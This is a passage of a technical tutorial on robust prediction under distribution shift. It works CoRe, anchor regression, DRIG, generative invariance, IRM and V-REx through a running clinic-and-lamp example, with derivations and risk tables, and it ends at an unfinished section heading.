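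Either of two changes makes Theorem 2 correct. The first keeps the shift class and replaces the penalty with √E[Var(ℓ | Y, ID)], the square root of the variance-of-loss penalty. The second keeps the penalty and limits each group's shift to ξ. The second guarantee is weaker because it does not cover changes that affect a few people severely and most people not at all, such as glare that only appears in photographs of people with glasses.

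### Squared loss and added noise

Squared loss needs no approximation if the prediction is linear in style. Let e = Y − f(X) be the prediction error, R = E[e²] the training risk and V = E[Var(f(X) | Y, ID)] the variance-of-prediction penalty. Now add noise to the style of every example, with mean zero and covariance λΣ, independent of everything else given the label and identity. The noise changes the prediction by a random amount with mean square λV. This amount is uncorrelated with e, so the risk becomes

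R + λV.

This is the CoRe objective with weight λ, and the equality holds for any λ. Fitting with the penalty therefore has the same effect as fitting on data with extra style variation. The developer doesn't have to know what the style features are or how to alter them, because the repeated examples supply that information.

With λ = 3, the variance of style within objects in the running example effectively rises from 0.25 to 1. S is then as noisy as C, so the two features get equal weights, a = b = 1/3. For general λ, the weights are a = (1 + λ)/(6 + 2λ) and b = 2/(3 + λ). The training risk at λ = 3 is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 0.25, which is half the core-only fit's 0.50 but higher than the pooled fit's 0.17. If the link between style and label reverses, the risk rises to 1 + 1/9 + 1/36, or about 1.14. That is less than half the pooled fit's 2.39 but still worse than always guessing 0.

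For logistic loss, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the added risk. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is at most 1/4, so independent noise with covariance κΣ adds at most κV/8 to the risk, where V is now the within-group variance of the score. The penalty λV is therefore at least as large as the risk added by independent noise with covariance up to 8λ times the within-group covariance, again if the score is linear in style. The bound is loose for confident predictions, because a little noise has almost no effect on their expected loss.

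### Shifts that follow the error

The equality between penalty and noise depends on the shift being unrelated to the prediction error. The shift class of Theorem 2 also contains shifts that push each prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. If Σ is the same in all groups, the worst risk over the class is

(√R + √(ξV))² = R + ξV + 2√(ξRV).

The first two terms are the CoRe objective with λ = ξ. The third comes from the alignment between shift and error. For small ξ, it is much larger than the second because it grows with √ξ rather than ξ.

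For the λ = 3 fit and shifts with a mean square of 0.75 (ξ = 3), the risk is 0.25 + 0.75/9, or 0.33, if the shifts are independent of everything else. If they align with the prediction error, it is 0.62. Only an adversary or an unlucky coincidence would produce exactly the second case, but partial alignment is common. For example, a shift of −0.87Y has the same mean square and nearly removes the association between style and label, since S becomes 0.13Y + ε. The risk is then 0.53, much closer to the worst case than to the independent one.

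We can also test the approximations against this exact formula. The following table uses the λ = 3 fit and assumes all variables are Gaussian.

| Shift size ξ | Root mean square of the shift | Theorem 2 as published, without remainder | With root mean square over groups | Exact worst risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.277 | 0.282 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.386 | 0.412 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.485 | 0.531 | 0.622 |

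At ξ = 0.04, the published formula underestimates the increase over the training risk of 0.25 by about a fifth, and the corrected formula by about 6%. At ξ = 3, both underestimate the increase substantially. For the corrected formula, most of the shortfall is the second-order term ξV.

Second-order terms also matter for judging how much a penalty helps, since Bartl and colleagues show that, to first order, the ordinary optimum does as well in the worst case as a predictor chosen for robustness. In the running example, shifts with a root mean square of 0.05 can raise the pooled fit's risk from 0.1667 to 0.1950, and the best weights for shifts of that size, about (0.18, 0.64), only reduce this to 0.1944. A penalty therefore helps noticeably only when shifts are large enough that the terms omitted from a first-order expansion are no longer negligible.

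General formulas for the next term exist, but their conditions are restrictive. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives an exact second-order expansion where earlier work had an upper bound. For an ordinary expected loss, the conditions hold if the loss is strongly concave in the data. Squared loss is convex, so the expansion doesn't apply, and we need the direct calculation above instead.

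### Choosing the penalty weight

According to the theory, λ should be √ξ when the penalty is the standard deviation of the loss, subject to the correction for groups. When the penalty is the variance of the prediction under squared loss, λ should be ξ if the shifts are independent of the error. In their experiments, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mostly penalised the variance of the logit with a classification loss, for which neither rule is exact.

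The usual estimate of the penalty also shrinks it, because the average squared distance from a pair's mean is, in expectation, half the true variance. Together with the factor of 39 from the earlier case of 500 pairs among 20,000 examples, this makes the estimated penalty about 1/78 of V, so a developer who wants the effect of λ = 3 has to set λ to 234.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ reached before the validation loss rises considerably, a choice they call somewhat subjective. If the validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, they show how much the penalty increases the loss on that distribution, but not how much it will help after a shift. In the running example, a developer who accepts a 10% increase in risk would choose λ = 0.86, and one who accepts 50% would choose λ = 3. These choices cover independent shifts with a root mean square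 of 0.46 and 0.87, respectively. Each developer has set the size of the shift covered by how much accuracy they will give up, without using any information about the lamps or scanners.

A strict tolerance can also rule out useful protection. In the experiment on image quality and glasses, CoRe raised the error from 2% to 13% on images like those in training but lowered it from 65% to 28% when the link between quality and glasses was reversed. A developer who allowed an increase in error of at most five percentage points would have rejected that fit. In some data sets, the exact value of λ may matter less than this suggests. On the small collection of photographs of ten people, CoRe had a lower test error than pooled training over a wide range of λ.

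Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen propose comparing the penalty for the pooled fit and the CoRe fit on held-out groups. If both values are small, style probably has little influence on either predictor, and the choice of λ is not critical. A much larger value for the pooled fit suggests that it relies on features that vary within objects. The comparison can't predict how far those features will move or whether they will move with the label. For the λ = 3 fit, the risk is 0.33 or 0.53 depending only on whether they move with the label.

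## Anchor regression and DRIG

Repeated examples of one object show how style varies within that object, but they may reveal little about how style differs between hospitals, cameras or years. Anchor regression and DRIG instead use environment labels. They build the class of shifts from differences between known environments. In a linear model, they minimise the worst-case squared loss over that class exactly, without the error term in CoRe's theorem for bounded shifts.

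Suppose the data in the running example come from two clinics of equal size with different lamps. In one clinic S = Y + ε + 0.5, and in the other S = Y + ε − 0.5. Everything else is the same.

### Why not predict from causes alone

Haavelmo observed that causes give stable predictions. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reversed this with invariant causal prediction, which uses stable predictions to find causes. As Bühlmann describes it, the method tests, for each subset of the inputs, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all observed environments. It then selects the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, all selected inputs are direct causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α.

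This guarantee holds even if the environments do not differ, in which case the procedure will usually select nothing. It limits false discoveries but does not ensure that the procedure finds the causes. The guarantee assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

In the running example, Y causes both inputs, so neither is a cause of Y. With enough data, the empty subset and {C} pass the test, and the two subsets containing S fail. The passing subsets have no element in common, so the procedure selects nothing. C is a stable predictor, but a method that selects only causes leaves it out.

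Causal prediction can be too cautious even when the inputs are causes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, give an example in which A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, H is hidden, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. In use, a constant shift v replaces A. The causal coefficient then has risk 5 for every v, because its error 2H + noise does not depend on the shift. Pooled regression gives a coefficient of 5/3, which has lower risk as long as |v| is below 2, twice the size of the shifts in training. Someone who expects shifts of about the size already seen would pay a lot for the causal coefficient's protection against much larger ones.

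### The objective and its theorem

An anchor is an observed variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as an indicator for the clinic or the date. Rothenhäusler and colleagues collect the inputs X, the label Y and any hidden variables H in one vector and assume that

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + e + MA.

The matrix B contains the effects of these variables on each other, and M contains the effects of the anchor. Both matrices are unknown. The noise e has mean zero and is independent of A. X and Y also have mean zero.

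For a coefficient vector b, let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error and P_A r the part of it that is linear in A. If the anchor is a set of environment indicators, P_A r is simply the mean error in each environment. Anchor regression minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second penalises mean errors that differ between them. To compute the estimator, one multiplies the environment means of X and Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from these means unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. Only the training data need to include A.

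Now suppose that in use a shift v replaces MA. The theorem states that, for every b, the anchor objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The symbol ⪯ means that, in every direction, the squared shift is at most γ times the mean squared shift that the anchor produced in training. If the anchor produced no shift in some direction, the class contains no shifts in that direction.

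The proof takes only a few lines. Solving the linear system expresses every variable as a linear function of e + MA, so r = wᵀ(e + MA) for some vector w that depends on b. In training, r − P_A r = wᵀe and P_A r = wᵀMA. In use, r = wᵀ(e + v), and since e has mean zero, the risk is

E[(wᵀe)²] + (wᵀv)².

By the definition of the class, (wᵀv)² is at most γ E[(wᵀMA)²], and a shift proportional to M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀw reaches this bound. Adding the two terms gives the anchor objective. We don't need to know w, B or M, because the training errors already contain the two quantities we need.

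The theorem also covers random shifts if they are independent of e. This condition excludes shifts that follow the prediction error.

### What γ does

With γ = 0, anchor regression removes all differences between environments and fits what remains, which gives the best predictor if there is no shift. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression is the same as pooled least squares. Pooled training on several environments therefore protects against shifts up to their typical size in the training data. As γ goes to infinity, the method first makes the mean errors in the environments as small as possible and then minimises the remaining error. If the anchor affects Y only through X and there are enough anchors, this limit is two-stage least squares and recovers the causal coefficients.

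For the example with the hidden variable, the risks follow directly from the equations:

| γ | Coefficient of X | Risk without a shift | Risk at v = 1.8 | Causal coefficient is better when \|v\| exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 1.41 |
| 1 (pooled) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 3.46 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | – |

With γ = 5, the theorem covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. Well beyond that limit, the fit still has lower risk than the causal coefficient, but its worst-case risk is no longer the lowest possible.

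If the fits for γ = 0 and γ = ∞ agree, so do all the fits in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability and show that, under further conditions, the coefficients are then causal effects. They used a weaker version to rank associations between genes in 13 human tissues, by checking which coefficients stay away from zero for all γ between 0 and 1. The top-ranked associations from one tissue reappeared in other tissues more often than the lasso's, a standard sparse regression method. This is evidence that the associations replicate, but it doesn't show that predictions improve. Lasso predictions explained an average of 37% of the variance within a tissue and none in a different one.

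### Two kinds of data, one predictor

In the running example, the mean error in each clinic is −0.5b or 0.5b, so the anchor objective is

(1 − a − b)² + a² + b²/4 + γb²/4.

With γ = 3 this becomes (1 − a − b)² + a² + b². Its minimum is 1/3, at a = b = 1/3. By the theorem, no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk over constant style shifts with δ² ≤ 3 × 0.25, or |δ| up to 0.87.

This is the same fit as CoRe with λ = 3, because the clinics' style means each lie 0.5 from their average, which is exactly one standard deviation of ε. Both penalties measure how much predictions change when style moves by a typical amount. CoRe estimates this amount from photographs of the same person, while anchor regression uses the average errors of two clinics.

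More generally, suppose style enters the input linearly through W, as in the theorem for unlimited shifts, and the environments differ only in their style means. CoRe's penalty on the variance of the prediction is then θᵀWΣWᵀθ, where Σ is the covariance of style within objects. The anchor penalty has the same form, with the between-environment covariance of the style means in place of Σ. If the two matrices are proportional, both methods give the same set of predictors as the penalty weight varies, and only the scale of the weight differs. For example, with clinic means at ±1, γ = 0.75 gives a = b = 1/3.

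CoRe and anchor regression rely on different kinds of variation in style. If each patient is photographed under only one lamp, CoRe fails, but anchor regression can still use differences between clinics. If all clinics use the same mixture of lamps, the clinic means are the same and only repeated photographs of the same patient help.

The two guarantees also differ, even for the same predictor. The anchor theorem gives the (1/3, 1/3) fit a worst-case risk of 0.33. The fit's worst-case risk is 0.62 over CoRe's class with the same mean squared shift, and that class includes shifts aligned with the error. Neither class contains the full reversal of the link between style and label. That reversal depends on the label and is larger than CoRe's class allows at this setting.

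### What the anchor may affect

Economists who use a variable such as A to estimate a causal effect normally have to assume that it influences Y only through X. Anchor regression also allows A to affect Y directly or to affect the hidden variables. The limit γ = ∞ then no longer recovers the causal coefficients, but the worst-case theorem still holds.

Sometimes this is an advantage over the causal coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues constructed a case in which the anchor moves the hidden variable, then shifted that variable further in the test data. The causal coefficient did worse than every other fit they compared, at every shift size.

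But the class may also contain a less useful kind of shift than the developer intended. Suppose the clinic with the brighter lamp also sees sicker patients, so that the mean of Y is 0.5 there and −0.5 in the other clinic. C and S both follow Y, and the lamp also shifts S, so the means of S are ±1. For the mean error to be the same in both clinics, the weights must satisfy a + 2b = 1. The best such weights are about (0.24, 0.38), so even with γ = ∞ the predictor puts more weight on style than on the core feature.

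This is the correct answer when lamp brightness and illness rise together in the same proportion, because a brighter image then indicates sicker patients. If only the lamp changes, by δ, the risk is 0.24 + 0.15δ², which exceeds the core-only fit's 0.50 once |δ| passes 1.34. Using "hospital" as an anchor therefore does not guarantee protection against differences between hospitals when they occur separately. A third clinic with a different combination of lamp and patients could separate the two effects.

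### Choosing γ

If X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, γ determines which quantile of the expected squared error, taken across values of the anchor, is minimised. The anchor objective equals the α-quantile of these errors when γ is the α-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Minimising the 95% quantile means setting γ = 3.84. The pooled fit, γ = 1, minimises roughly the 68% quantile, and γ = 3 the 92% quantile. This interpretation applies to many environments with normally distributed style means, not to the two clinics above, but it gives a sense of how conservative a value of γ is.

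Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from two temperature measures, humidity and wind speed, and used the day as the anchor. They split the data into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best γ was about 2 (the Gaussian formula gives 2.71), and it reduced that quantile by 10% compared with pooled regression. For the 5% quantile, which reflects the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. They found these values using the test days, so the 10% is somewhat optimistic.

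They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, holding out entire environments and picking the value that minimizes a chosen quantile of the error. This suits the problem better than tuning CoRe on unshifted validation data, but it still assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments in much the same way as the training environments differ from each other.

### DRIG and shifts in variance

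Anchor regression responds only to differences in means. Suppose both clinics have lamps of the same average brightness, but the second clinic's lamp flickers, so the variance of ε is 0.25 in the first clinic and 0.75 in the second. The mean errors are equal, so the penalty is zero. Anchor regression therefore returns the pooled fit, now (1/4, 1/2), for every γ, even though it is clear from the data that style is unstable.

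Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that uses such differences. They call it DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. Let R_k(b) be the risk in environment k, R_min(b) the lowest of these risks, and ω_k weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

R_min(b) + γ Σ_k ω_k (R_k(b) − R_min(b)).

In their linear model, the relationships between the variables are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the noise may differ. The noise components may depend on each other, which allows for hidden confounders. Let Q_k be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise in environment k. The main assumption is that some reference environment, numbered 0, satisfies Q₀ ⪯ Q_k for every k. Noise in the reference environment is then smallest in every direction, so R₀ is the lowest risk for every b. Developers can check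 the assumption on their data, because it is equivalent to the same inequality between the matrices of average squares and products of the observed inputs and labels.

With γ = 0, DRIG is least squares on the reference environment alone, and with γ = 1 it is the pooled fit (if the weights match the environments' shares of the data). As γ grows, the differences in risk dominate the objective. At their minimum the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the average gradient of the risk over all environments equals the gradient in the reference environment. Shen and colleagues call this condition gradient invariance. The risks can still differ, for instance because labels are noisier in some environments.

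The robustness theorem has an even shorter proof than the one for anchor regression. The prediction error is wᵀ times the noise, so its expected square is wᵀQ_k w in environment k. If test noise v replaces the training noise, the risk is wᵀE[vvᵀ]w. DRIG therefore minimises the worst risk over all v with

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ Q₀ + γ Σ_k ω_k (Q_k − Q₀).

In the flickering-lamp example, DRIG's penalty is γb²/4, because the extra variance of 0.5 occurs in half of the data. With γ = 3, the fit is again (1/3, 1/3).

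Differences in variance can also protect against shifts in many more directions than differences in means. Shen and colleagues point out that with two environments, and so only two mean vectors, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, no matter how many inputs there are. The matrix Q₁ − Q₀ can cover all dimensions if the second environment perturbs every variable. In the clinics, where only style changes, the bound still excludes the reversal at every γ, because it leaves the variance of Y at 1 and so allows no correlation between the style noise and the label.

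### When anchor regression is a special case

Shen and colleagues prove that the two objectives are identical if environments differ only by mean shifts, the anchor value is zero in the reference environment, and the weights equal the environments' shares of the data. They also state that for additive interventions DRIG's shift class contains anchor regression's, but the original pair of clinics shows that this requires a condition on the reference environment.

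With style means of 0.5 and −0.5, the mean square of the style noise is the same in both clinics. Either clinic satisfies the reference assumption, but the two clinics' risks are equal for every a and b, so DRIG's penalty is always zero. DRIG returns the pooled fit (1/4, 1/2), while anchor regression with γ = 3 gives (1/3, 1/3) and protects against larger shifts. The containment holds if the reference environment has no mean shift and the others have at least as much variance.

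We can restore the penalty by measuring S relative to one clinic's mean. That clinic then has mean 0 and becomes a proper reference, while the other has mean 1 or −1. With γ = 1.5, DRIG now gives (1/3, 1/3). The guarantee now covers shifts away from the chosen clinic instead of the average, so the choice of zero is part of the specification.

Comparing the two methods at the same γ can also be misleading. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, X has a causal coefficient of 2, and one of two environments adds an intervention to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1. With γ = 5, the coefficient is 2.24 for anchor regression and 2.12 for DRIG. Anchor regression has lower risk than the causal coefficient until the mean square of the test intervention is 2.6 times as large as in training, and DRIG does until it is 5.8 times as large. Without an intervention, DRIG has higher risk than anchor regression,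 0.89 compared with 0.82. With only one input, anchor regression with γ = 21 would give exactly DRIG's coefficient. DRIG's real advantage is in directions where the environments differ in variance but not in mean, because anchor regression cannot match it there at any γ.

### Experiments on cells and intensive care

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene expression in single human cells. They took the ten most highly expressed genes and predicted one from the other nine. The training data had 11,485 observations without intervention and ten further environments, each with 100 to 500 cells in which experimenters had perturbed one of the ten genes. The test data had hundreds of environments, each with a perturbation of some other gene, which the predictor never observes. They evaluated the methods on the 50 test environments where least squares fitted to the unperturbed data did worst.

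The worst test error fell as γ increased and changed little beyond γ = 5. DRIG generally did better than anchor regression, which suggests that the differences in variance carried useful information. Both did better than group DRO, which minimises the risk in the worst training environment. The choice of test environments guarantees that least squares looks bad, which limits what we can learn from comparing the other methods with it. This choice may also explain why all the reported quantiles of the error improved with γ, with no visible loss of accuracy in the easier cases. The comparison between DRIG and anchor regression is more informative, because the choice of test environments did not depend on either method.

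In the second experiment, the methods predicted the average heart rate of patients 48 to 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The training data were 784 observations from hospitals in four regions of the United States, with one environment per region and 31 inputs. The test data were 67 observations from a Boston hospital that was not in the training data. DRIG had a lower test error than pooled regression, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. The reference assumption did not hold in these data, so the theorem doesn't explain DRIG's lower error. It is encouraging that DRIG worked anyway, but 67 observations from one hospital are weak evidence about the worst case across hospitals.

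Both experiments still require a choice of γ. Shen and colleagues leave this choice to domain expertise when there are no data from the test environment, and offer adaptive versions of DRIG when some are available.

### Other kinds of label

Squared error is a poor fit for labels such as partly observed survival times or ratings on an ordered scale. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) replaces it with the negative log-likelihood of a model for the whole distribution of Y given X. The penalty acts on score residuals, which measure how much each observation's likelihood would change if its prediction moved slightly. For normal linear regression with constant variance, the method reduces to anchor regression.

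The exact worst-case theorem does not hold for the generalisation. The remaining result is that, with an infinite penalty, a mean score residual that is linear in the anchor stays the same under any intervention on the anchor. There is no similar guarantee for the rest of the residual distribution.

Kook and colleagues applied the method to house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, leaving out one town at a time. A moderate penalty improved predictions for the three districts that were hardest to predict, but a very strong one made them worse again. In most other towns, predictions got worse as the penalty increased, a trade-off one would expect from a method designed for the worst case.

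### Using unlabelled inputs from the new environment

Another line of work rejects the worst-case formulation altogether. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, assume that Y = βᵀX + u, where hidden confounders may correlate X with the noise u. Their key assumption is that the covariance K between X and u is the same in training and in use. The method estimates β and K from the training data and takes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs from unlabelled cases in the new environment. It then predicts

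βᵀx + KᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

The method has no γ to choose, and the authors claim that its performance does not depend on the strength of the shift. In *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) add a Bayesian version with prediction intervals and describe the approach as a departure from minimax robustness.

In the running example, β = 0 and K = (1, 1). If we knew these values, the prediction after a constant style shift would be C/6 + 2(S − δ)/3. Its risk is 1/6 for every δ, compared with 1/2 for the core-only fit, and it keeps all the information in style. The improvement comes from knowing δ, which we can learn from the unlabelled inputs. Anchor regression solves a different problem, because its predictor must be fixed before any of those inputs are available. The new method needs them, so a clinic can't use it to make a prediction for its first patient.

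The assumptions are also strong. Estimating β and K requires environments whose mean inputs span the input space, and the two clinics don't meet this requirement because C has mean 0 in both. As environments come closer to violating it, the Bayesian version gives more weight to its prior, which avoids unstable estimates but can't supply the missing information.

Even with the correct β and K from training, the method can fail if the new clinic has sicker patients. If the mean of Y rises by 1, the means of C and S rise too, and subtracting them removes the evidence that these patients are sicker. The risk is then 1.17, compared with 0.19 for the original pooled fit (1/6, 2/3). If the link between style and label reverses, K changes and the risk rises to 5.5. That change would at least be detectable from the unlabelled inputs, because their covariance matrix is incompatible with the K from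 training.

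## Invariant risk minimisation and equal-risk penalties

Anchor regression and DRIG assume the inputs already follow a linear model. For images, a method must also learn a representation, a function that turns the raw input into more useful features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (V-REx) use environment labels to look for a representation whose relationship with the target label is stable across environments. Their success depends mainly on how many environments there are per style feature.

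### The same best predictor in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small example. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), so both weights depend on the environment. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would reject even this regression because Y is noisier in the second environment, whereas IRM only requires the best predictor to be the same.

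Formally, a representation Φ is invariant if a single function w, applied to Φ(X), has the lowest possible risk in every environment at once. For squared and logistic loss, this means that E[Y | Φ(X)] is the same function in all environments. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(v∘Φ) over v for every environment e.

This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and minimises

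Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk. For squared loss it equals 2E[Φ² − ΦY], so a zero penalty means E[Φ²] = E[ΦY] in every environment.

The main theorem, which covers linear representations, assumes that Y is a linear function of core features plus independent noise, and that the d inputs are a linear mixture of core and style features from which the core features can be recovered. If a representation of rank r has the same best linear predictor in more than d − r + d/r training environments, that predictor is also the best one in all other environments. The training environments must be in general position, a condition that excludes redundant environments and holds for almost all choices. For 1,000 pixels and r = 10, the theorem requires more than 1,090 environments.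 Arjovsky and colleagues call this number pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to extend the theorem to non-linear representations but could not.

### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, compare the risks themselves. V-REx minimises

average of the risks Rₑ + λ · variance of the risks Rₑ across environments.

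Krueger and colleagues assume that future shifts resemble the differences between training environments but may be larger. Group DRO guards against mixtures of the training environments, whose risks are weighted averages of the training risks. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, as in 2R₁ − R₂, as long as the weights sum to 1. If all training risks are equal, every such combination has the same value.

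We can try this on the running example, with S = Y + ε in one environment and S = 0.5Y + ε in the other. For S = kY + ε, the risk of aC + bS is

(1 − a − kb)² + a² + b²/4.

The risks at k = 1 and k = 0.5 are equal if b = 0 or if 1 − a − b = −(1 − a − b/2), which simplifies to b = 4(1 − a)/3. The lowest risk on this second line is 0.357 in both environments, at (a, b) = (5/14, 6/7), where the predictor overstates Y by 21% at k = 1 and understates it by 21% at k = 0.5. The core-only fit also has equal risks, but they are higher, at 0.5. The V-REx solution is therefore (5/14, 6/7) even with an infinite penalty.

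| Fit | Weights on C, S | Risk, S = Y + ε | Risk, S = 0.5Y + ε | Risk, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.26, 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 2.04 |
| V-REx, infinite penalty | 0.36, 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| Other solution of the IRMv1 constraint | −0.14, 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 4.20 |
| Core-only | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

V-REx does worse than pooled training in all three columns. IRMv1's constraint holds at both the core-only fit, (1/2, 0), and (−1/7, 6/7). Both have an average training risk of exactly 0.5, so IRMv1's objective doesn't favour the core-only fit.

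A third environment with a different link strength removes both unwanted solutions. For fixed weights with b ≠ 0, the risk is a quadratic function of k, which can take the same value at no more than two points. If the risks are equal in all three environments, b must therefore be 0, and the best remaining predictor is the core-only fit. The same argument works for the IRMv1 constraint.

The quadratic also shows which shifts an equal-risk penalty covers. With training environments at k = 1, 0.5 and 0, the risk under a full reversal (k = −1) is exactly 3R₁ − 8R₂ + 6R₃ for every choice of weights, so if the three risks are equal, the risk under reversal equals them too. With only the first two environments, no combination of R₁ and R₂ gives the risk under reversal, so making them equal offers no protection. The large coefficients amplify errors in the training risks. For example, an error of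 0.01 in R₂ changes the extrapolated risk by 0.08.

A third environment that barely differs from the other two also helps little in practice. If its link strength is 0.9, the fit (5/14, 6/7) has risk 0.328 there, close to its risk of 0.357 in the other two. This fit then has a lower V-REx objective than the core-only fit unless λ exceeds about 800.

Krueger and colleagues prove that, in linear structural models, equal squared-error risks recover the causal coefficients if the environments include three distinct interventions on every input. Three are again needed because the risk is quadratic in the value an intervention sets. The result also requires the noise in Y to be the same in every environment. If one hospital's labels are noisier, even a perfect core-only predictor has unequal risks, and V-REx penalises it. IRM tolerates such noise because the noise leaves E[Y | C] unchanged. V-REx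 has the advantage when only the distribution of the inputs changes. Every predictor based on the full input is then invariant in IRM's sense, so IRM has nothing to correct, while V-REx still penalises a predictor that does badly on one environment's inputs.

### How many environments are enough

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a binary label with normally distributed core and style features, assuming unlimited data. The core features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the q style features depend on the environment. For linear representations, they conclude that IRM recovers the best core-only predictor if there are more than q environments and relies on style features otherwise.

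The failure for small E can be reproduced with two style features and two clinics. In clinic A, S₁ = Y + ε₁ and S₂ = ε₂, and in clinic B the roles are swapped. Each style feature predicts Y in only one clinic, but their sum is Y + ε₁ + ε₂ in both. The best prediction from C and this sum is C/4 + (S₁ + S₂)/2, with risk 0.25 in each clinic. It satisfies the IRM constraint and has zero V-REx penalty. If the link between style and Y reverses in both clinics, its risk rises to 1.75. Even a predictor that uses the sum alone has a training risk of 1/3, lower than the core-only predictor's 1/2.

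The general proof relies on finding a combination of style features whose mean, divided by its variance, is the same in every environment. This requires solving E linear equations in q unknowns, which have a solution whenever E ≤ q and the style means are linearly independent. In simulations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that predictors based on style alone could outperform the core-only predictor until E came close to q minus the number of core features.

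The positive half of the result needs a small correction. The proof relies on a condition on the means and variances of style that can't hold with exactly q + 1 environments, because the means then satisfy only one linear relation. A counterexample with q = 1 has one core feature, with mean Y and variance 1, and one style feature, with mean 2Y and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 1.25Y and variance 0.5 in the second. Their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 2.25Y and variance 1.5 in the second. The best logistic weight on the sum is twice the coefficient of Y in the mean, divided by the variance. This is 3 in both environments, so the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. A classifier based on the sum misclassifies 1.7% of cases in the first environment and 3.3% in the second, compared with 15.9% for the core feature alone. If the link between style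 and Y in the first environment reverses, it misclassifies 76%. In this model, q + 2 environments are enough for almost all parameter values, and q + 1 are enough if style has the same variance in every environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment with three core and six style features, and the results fit the theory reasonably well. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as pooled training when the style links reversed. With more than six, it did nearly as well as the best core-only predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the unwanted solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. Training was also unstable and often ended at the pooled fit unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

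Nobody knows q for photographs or tissue scans, so a developer can't check whether a data set has enough environments. Some problems have few relevant style features, which may explain the successes with two environments, but this explanation depends on an assumption about the data.

### Representations that behave differently outside the training data

With non-linear representations, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM constraint and still relies on style in new environments. The construction has three steps, shown here for style features with variance 1:

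1. Draw a ball around the mean of the style features for each label in each training environment. In q dimensions, most points lie at a distance of about √q from their mean, so a radius slightly larger than that captures almost all training examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the core features. Outside them, let it output core and style.
3. Apply the weights that pooled training would choose for these features.

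For q = 100 and balls with a radius of √200, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. On the rest, the predictor is identical to the best core-only predictor, so the gradient penalty and the variance of the classification errors across environments are both tiny. In a new environment whose style means are far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like the pooled fit. If the links between style and label reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

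Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out that this construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They also cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can improve on pooled training only when the environments overlap substantially. The theorem shows only that a bad predictor exists, and gradient descent may not find it. But a guarantee would have to exclude such predictors, and neither the IRM nor the V-REx objective does.

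### The gradient penalty tests less than invariance

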